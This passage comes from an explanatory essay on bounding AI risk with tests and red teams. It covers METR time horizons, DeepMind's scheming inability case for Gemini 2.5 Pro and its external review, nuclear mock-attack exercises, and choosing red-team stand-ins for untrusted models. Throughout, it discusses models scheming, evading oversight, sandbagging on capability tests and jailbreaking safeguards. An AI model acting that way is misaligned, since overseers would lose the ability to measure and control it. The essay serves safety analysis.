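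Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues think this is why training on hacking exercises helped so little. It is also a reason to expect the result to go out of date, because developers have since made models much better at long tasks. RAND found that by June 2026 an ordinary AI agent could complete simulated multi-stage attacks in under an hour. OpenAI's tests covered what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025, but anyone with a copy of the published weights can combine them with better software or train them with newer methods.

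### How quickly a bound ages

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how long a test result stays useful. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. For o3 it was about 110 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In six months, that trend would multiply the horizon by

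2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

and take it to about 86 hours. A developer who tested in November and set its bound at 27 hours would be out by a factor of three in May.

A horizon is an estimate of typical performance, and a model can complete some tasks that are much longer. Suppose a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes 80% of tasks a fifth as long, and its success rate falls evenly as task length increases on a logarithmic scale. It would then complete 20% of tasks five times as long as its horizon, which take a skilled person 135 hours, or more than three working weeks. An attacker with several possible targets might accept a 20% success rate, even though an employer would not.

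In other ways the measure makes models look more capable than they are. METR calculates it from tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

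Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model could take over three days of an employee's work. It is less reassuring about attackers, because they can choose tasks that suit the model, while employees have to do whatever work comes up, however messy. It is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

The trend itself is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, describes an earlier forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks of that forecast, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous model, and the forecast looked much too low. By November it looked quite good, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Over six months, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 62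 hours if the doubling time were five months instead of 3.6, and to 108 hours if it were three months.

The shorter doubling times may be more likely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a group of AI forecasters reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. The 3.6-month doubling time probably already includes some of that acceleration, so halving it would probably overcorrect.

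One response is to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers build safety margins into their thresholds because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Suppose a developer considers a horizon of 160 hours dangerous, about a month of full-time work, and tests its models every six months. Dividing by 3.2 to allow for progress between tests gives a trigger of 50 hours. If better tools and prompts could also double a model's horizon after release, the trigger falls to 25 hours, which the best public models have already passed. Both the 160 hours and the doubling are guesses, but leaving out the margin amounts to assuming that nothing will improve.

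### Why DeepMind thought Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

A developer can combine test results with other premises in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument is a safety case based on the claim that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. A developer could instead argue that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model is unlikely to try. For an untrusted model, an inability argument has the advantage that it does not require knowing the model's goals.

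In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The setting is "internal deployment", in which staff use the model for work such as writing code and doing research. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who examined the case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its two main premises:

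- **What severe harm requires.** A misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and also at least basic situational awareness.
- **What the model lacks.** Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have that much stealth, or does not have enough situational awareness.

DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. If severe harm requires both, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect.

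DeepMind set its threshold for stealth by comparing the model with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those few people to succeed. DeepMind based its threshold for situational awareness on what it called expert consensus and cited two earlier works on how misaligned AI might behave.

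The evidence for the second premise came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth with that of only a few human volunteers, and advised readers to take the comparison with "a pinch of salt". It called the pass rate it chose for situational awareness "somewhat arbitrary". The model did poorly on situational awareness and moderately well on stealth, with low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the first of its two warning levels. At that level, DeepMind could no longer rule out that a model without extra safeguards would significantly undermine human control.

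The argument needs only one of the two inabilities to hold, but some errors would affect both findings. If each finding had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But if there were a 5% chance that the model was underperforming on purpose throughout, the chance that both were wrong would be at least 5%. The argument also depends heavily on the situational awareness finding, because the stealth scores were moderate.

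DeepMind expected the case to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for immediate successors within four months. At METR's latest rate, time horizons more than double in four months. Barrett and colleagues add that DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities listed as missing in the case, since a model that understands its surroundings and plans ahead is more useful.

### What the external reviewers found

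The six reviewers, some of whom had worked on safety-critical systems in other industries, spent about four person-months on the case. To guard against its authors' natural bias, they tried to show that it was wrong, but first they had to decide what it covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm for the case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees.

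Their main objection is that severe harm can occur without top human-level stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change without trying to hide anything, and the usual checks did not stop it.

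Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so only CrowdStrike is an example of severe harm by their definition. Both cases were also accidents, and very few software changes go so badly. A saboteur would have to find such a change and get it through review, but would be looking for one and would have to stay hidden only until it took effect. That takes some stealth, but not obviously as much as the most skilled humans have. The reviewers therefore seem to be right that DeepMind set the bar too high.

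The examples are weaker evidence against the premise about situational awareness, because a model must know something about the system it is working on to choose a harmful change. Barrett and colleagues reply that the deployment may provide this knowledge. A model can learn a good deal about where it is running from instructions, stored notes and internal documents, and an employee may carelessly give it more access than it needs. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, without the memory, tools and permissions it might have in deployment.

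The reviewers also found less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured much the same ability, noticing that a setting was preventing the model from finishing its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two supported DeepMind's claim well and two counted weakly against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models influenced people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being noticed. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities tested, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

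Some of the reviewers' standards are very demanding. They note that engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this with tests alone would take three billion trials without a failure, which no AI developer could run. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for deploying a model, while acknowledging that DeepMind may have meant it as research.

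DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply, and the review contains none, although the company had a chance to comment on a draft. One of the case's authors had also explained the main claim to the reviewers before they started. DeepMind had itself raised several of the objections in 2025. It listed deliberate underperformance, poor elicitation and the chance that companies would watch AI models less closely than employees as possible weaknesses, but still expected the case to hold for the near future. It could also point out that its September 2025 safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, which would answer the complaint about missing engineering documents but not the one about stealth.

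A weaker version of DeepMind's conclusion is probably still correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the tools it had in spring 2025, would most likely have failed at a long covert plan that depended on working out its own situation. But this is only an estimate of what the model could do, and DeepMind's case depended on an upper limit.

Companies that buy AI models need such arguments too. In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and others imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They tried to use DeepMind's case as part of the company's own, but withdrew the premise about oversight because DeepMind's assumptions about its own staff did not apply to the company's. They also had to account for the model becoming more capable while the case was in force,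 and for code already inside robots that customers had bought. They found that AI developers do not currently supply safety cases that their customers could build on in this way.

### Can tests show that a model is safe?

An inability argument depends on the model failing at something, and there are fewer and fewer tests that models fail. Zhang notes that by August 2025 the best models were within five percentage points of experts on one test of practical biological knowledge. After failing to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes, Anthropic warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". That wording leaves open the possibility that better methods would help.

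David Krueger is more pessimistic. He told Canada's House of Commons that tests can't show a system to be safe, and he expects no amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. Logically, he is right that tests fall short, because a model's repeated failures at a task don't prove that it can't do it.

A developer usually needs only good evidence that a particular attacker, with a stated budget, set of tools and amount of time, is unlikely to cause harm with the model, rather than proof that nobody could. Tests can provide this evidence when the tester is clearly stronger than the attacker, just as engineers approve a bridge by loading it with more weight than traffic will put on it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are fairly good evidence about a criminal group in 2025, because OpenAI had more skill and better methods than such a group and still could not make the model dangerous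 enough.

This answer has limits. In the Opus 4.6 case, Anthropic can't assume that it is the stronger party, because a state weapons programme may employ specialists who know more about weapons than anyone Anthropic could hire. With open-weight models, a tester who is stronger than the attackers of 2025 may be weaker than those of 2027, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

Capability tests are least conclusive when the adversary is the model itself. A tester can hardly be sure of being stronger than a model that may recognise the test and hold back. Further training helps somewhat, because it rewards the model for succeeding, and a model that still fails after thousands of rewarded attempts is more likely to be unable than unwilling. Reading the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, adds a different kind of evidence. A developer who uses both methods might reasonably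 conclude that a seemingly weak model is in fact weak. Neither method helps much with a model that matches experts on most tests, because there are few things it appears unable to do.

At that point the developer has to give up the inability argument and assume the model could cause the harm. Anthropic did something similar when it applied its safeguards to Claude Mythos 5.1 without being certain the model needed them. The developer then has to show that its safeguards would hold against an adversary as capable as the model, usually by having people or other models play that adversary.

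## Red teams and mock attacks as stand-ins for the real adversary

A red team is the people or models who play the adversary in a test. If a red team fails to break a defence, the defence probably holds against an adversary with about the same skill, time and equipment. The test doesn't show whether real adversaries are stronger. For example, a plant that passes every drill against the six attackers its regulator assumes may still fall to twelve.

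### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC has led mock commando attacks on American nuclear plants, known as force-on-force exercises, since 1991. After September 11, Congress required them at every plant every three years, Gardner (2026) reports for Reuters. Inspectors first study the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. Serving members of the US Special Operations Command then help the inspectors write scenarios aimed at the site's likely weaknesses, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. During the exercise, the mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Weapons and explosives are simulated, and the plant keeps its normal guard force on duty in case of a real attack.

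GAO found that the mock attackers may use only the number of people, explosives, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. So when the commissioners left two weapons out of that threat in 2003, they also left them out of the exercises, which therefore could not show whether guards would cope with them.

GAO watched three of these inspections at two sites after the 2003 revision. In one inspection, at least some attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises. They reached their targets in two, although the guards may already have "killed" them by then. In two exercises, guards left their outer posts once they had counted as many attackers as the official threat contains, and so stopped covering a gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter. Relying on the capability bound in this way is sensible in an exercise, but real attackers could have more people waiting outside.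 The owner spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the site then passed a second inspection.

Several artificial conditions made the guards' job easier. Before one exercise, an employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have revealed the attackers' targets to the guards. During another inspection, guards could see attackers taking up positions inside the protected area. Plants knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and attacks usually began soon after the agreed start time. Exercises ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so a success at the outer fence left the inner defences untested. Faulty laser equipment could distort the result in either direction. But a failure is more informative than a pass because most of these conditions favoured the guards.

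Lyman recalls that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and guards at 27 of them could not stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. In 2025, by the NRC's count, guards succeeded in 30 of 33 exercises and failed in two. In the remaining one, the attackers disabled only part of the equipment they needed to disable. These figures are better evidence about the industry than about any one plant, because each site faced only two exercises in three years. At 95% confidence, a plant that stops both attacks could still fail to stop up to 78% of attacks of the same kind, or up to 95% if it has faced only one.

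By 2006 the NRC had approved an option to test plants against attackers stronger than the official threat. Such an exercise could show how much stronger an attacker would have to be to win, which passing an ordinary exercise cannot show. But the option was voluntary and open only to plants that had clearly defeated the first two mock attacks, so it excluded the plants most likely to lose to attackers slightly stronger than the official threat.

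### The move to company-run drills

*Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, February 2026) proposed three changes on behalf of the NRC staff. The NRC would run two exercises in a single inspection every three years, stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and let companies write the scenarios, subject to its approval.

The commissioners went further in April. Under their decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC will still run one exercise per site in the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028, and inspect another run by the company. After that, the NRC will only observe a single company-run exercise, and it plans to stop supplying the mock attackers and laser equipment. According to Lyman, the staff had not offered the commissioners this option. A plan for the transition is due by June 2028, so important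 details are still undecided.

In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the change. He argued that companies know their plants better than the NRC does and can make the scenarios more realistic, while the NRC will still choose the target. He also expects both sides to learn more once they stop thinking about who won. King estimates that inspectors would spend 144 to 208 hours on an inspection with two exercises, and about 32 hours less on one with a single exercise, compared with 393 hours under the old procedure.

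Lyman's main objection is the conflict of interest. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and argues that they violate the NRC's mandate from Congress to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results. The industry had proposed a similar scheme before September 2001. Lyman recounts that David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who then led the exercises, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

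The NRC told Gardner that conflicts of interest matter much less when an exercise is for training and nobody passes or fails. This is only partly convincing, because a company that isn't graded has less reason to rig the exercise but still has to pay to fix whatever it reveals, which cost $37 million in the case GAO saw. Groom is probably right that company staff know the weak points best. The NRC could use that knowledge without giving up control by asking staff where they would attack and then hiring its own attackers.

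E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture* quotes NRC Chairman Ho Nieh as calling nuclear plants "among the most hardened and most well-protected industrial facilities" in the country. Independent exercises provide some of the best evidence of whether he is right.

In a less noticed change that could matter as much, the staff plan to limit how many features of the official threat a single exercise can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. King explains that scenarios should stay challenging but reasonable for a private guard force. The commissioners had already applied that test when they set the official threat in 2003. Applying it again means that a plant can do well in an exercise without facing everything it is supposed to withstand. The limit should prevent implausible combinations, and different exercises could cover different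 features. But with one exercise every three years, the NRC would need at least six years to see all the features if each exercise covered half of them.

### How a red team's budget sets the assumed attacker

AI developers use red teams to test safeguards against misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. That separation is harder for a nuclear company that runs its own drills.

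Product certifiers use a formal points system to measure the effort an attack requires. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. In the general version of this method, as GlobalPlatform (2026) summarises it, time scores from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise scores from 0 for an amateur to 8 for a team of several kinds of expert, and knowledge of the product scores from 0 for public information to 11 for the most sensitive. On these three factors, an amateur who breaks a product in three days with public information scores 1, while a team with the maximum for each scores 38.

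An AI red team's budget describes an attacker in much the same way, whether or not the developer intends it to:

| Resource | A small allowance represents | A large allowance represents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Someone who gives up after an evening | A group that keeps trying for months |
| Money | Someone with one ordinary account | Someone who can hire help or buy a working jailbreak |
| Expertise | A novice | Specialists in AI and in the harmful field |
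| Access | A customer who risks losing the account | An insider, or someone whom bans do not slow down |
| Knowledge of the defence | An outsider who has to guess | A former employee, or anyone after a leak |

Knowledge is usually the easiest of these to grant in full, since the developer only has to explain the safeguards to the red team. Under Kerckhoffs's principle the developer should do this, because the test result then still applies if the design leaks.

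*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could choose a budget and use the result. It assumes the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The red team's members must be more competent than such novices on average, have at least the same access and resources, and have a good incentive to succeed. The developer records how many harmful requests each member gets the model to fulfil, and how many hours this takes. Constant account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer tells members when the system would have banned them instead of banning them, and adds to their hours the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban.

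If a red team spends 1,000 hours and finds nothing, the rule of three implies that it could still find holes at a rate of up to 3 per 1,000 hours. An equally skilled attacker with 100 hours would have up to a 26% chance of success, and ten such attackers would have up to a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If the attackers are novices who work a tenth as fast as the red team, those limits fall to 3% and 26%. The argument therefore depends mostly on the red team's extra skill, which the test does not measure. A developer could measure it by giving the red team and some novices the same task on an older, weaker safeguard and comparing their times.

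This calculation also treats all hours as equal. A hundred people who each work for ten hours will never try an idea that takes 50 hours to develop, but a single determined attacker might.

### From hours of effort to risk

Google DeepMind's paper notes that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that linking this to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues propose making this link by estimating how long a harmful project takes with and without the model, and how many people would be willing to spend that long on it.

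Suppose 64 novices a year want to cause a disaster, and the number willing to keep working halves with every ten weeks the project takes. Without AI, the project takes 50 weeks, so two finish. A model without safeguards cuts this to 20 weeks, and 16 finish. If safeguards add 15 weeks of searching for jailbreaks, the project takes 35 weeks and about six finish. The model then adds about four disasters a year instead of 14. To limit the increase to one, the safeguards would have to delay each attacker by about 24 weeks.

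The result depends heavily on how persistent people are. If the number of people still trying halves every 20 weeks instead of every ten, the same safeguards leave about eight extra disasters instead of four. Clymer and colleagues would estimate such inputs partly by surveying experts. That may be the best available method, but the experts who forecast the novice laboratory trial were badly wrong about a simpler question.

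The example also assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. The Joint Interpretation Library scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, because an attack that took months to discover may be easy to repeat once someone publishes a script. A red team could spend 2,000 hours finding a jailbreak that works on almost any question, which others could then copy in a few minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to pay people who report jailbreaks, and to buy jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might spend. The red team keeps searching after release, and the developer has to fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses its limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. Nuclear plants can go three years between exercises that the NRC runs or observes, but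 weaknesses in their guarding don't spread online as quickly as jailbreaks can.

If all this goes well, the developer has good evidence that novices will rarely succeed. The safety case must separately establish that the model adds this kind of risk only by helping novices. The red team cannot test that claim, and a developer worried about state laboratories would need a different one.

### Choosing a stand-in for an untrusted model

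A developer can usually hire people who are better than a novice at breaking safeguards, but it may have nobody as capable as its own newest model. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) plans, as a precaution, for untrusted models that work against Google DeepMind as hard as they can, without predicting that they will. A developer that makes this assumption about a model's intentions still has to decide how capable the red team's version of the model should be.

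There are three main options for setting a red team's abilities: grant it every ability, limit it to those measured in the model, or start from those measurements and add a margin. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, any failed step exposes it, and tests show the model succeeding at each step half the time.

| Assumption | Success at each step | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | 50% | 0.1% |
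| Measured ability plus a margin | 60% | 0.6% |
| Every ability | 100% | 100% |

Assuming that the model has every ability is the safest choice and the most burdensome. The developer needs no capability tests to justify this assumption, and hidden abilities can't undermine it. But the developer may have to restrict useful work heavily, or may find that no defence passes, in which case the test is no more useful than minimax against an unlimited attacker. A hard spending limit would still pass unless the developer also assumes that the model can remove it.

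This option misleads when the developer's threat model grants the adversary every ability but the developer tests with ordinary people. A red team with full access and complete knowledge of the defence is still only as clever as its members. If they fail, the developer has learned that these people could not break the defence, which is a much weaker result than showing that an adversary with every ability could not.

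Matching the red team's abilities to the model's measured abilities allows the lightest defences and the most useful work from the model. But it requires thorough capability tests, and new ones whenever the model or its tools improve. It understates the risk when the measurements are too low. If the model in the example had held back during testing and could complete each step 80% of the time, its chance of completing the plan would be 11%, about 110 times the estimate.

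People are also poor imitations of a model, even when their average skill is similar. A person can't unlearn how to plan, or recall as many technical papers as a model can. Ten people working 40 hours each put in 400 hours, which 1,000 copies of a model would match in 24 minutes. A developer could ask the untrusted model to play the attacker, which ought to match its abilities exactly, but a model that wanted to hide those abilities would have good reason to play badly.

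The burden of adding a margin falls between those of the other options, and the developer has to justify the margin's size. It should at least cover better tools and prompts, and any progress before the next test. A margin works well against small errors of this kind but does little against a large hidden ability. In the example, the true risk of 11% is still about 18 times the estimate with the margin. The developer may also trust the higher figure too much because it looks cautious.

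A developer can make a different choice for each ability. It could grant full knowledge of the defence, which adds little work, and use a margin for skills that would take a lot of effort to defend against. That seems reasonable for a model far below expert level. As models approach that level, the developer should move closer to granting every ability in full.

All three options are weakest when the model is more capable than any person or system that can stand in for it. The developer can compensate by giving the stand-in more time, more attempts or better information than the model would have. These advantages help with plans the stand-in can think of, but may not help it find plans that only a more capable attacker would see.

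Developers could use pairs of past models to test whether such advantages make up for a weaker attacker. The older model would play the attacker with the proposed advantages, and its successor would play the same role without them. If the older model did at least as well across several generations, the advantages would probably be enough for another increase in capability of similar size. They might not be enough for a larger increase, and the comparison would fail if the newer model had deliberately played badly.
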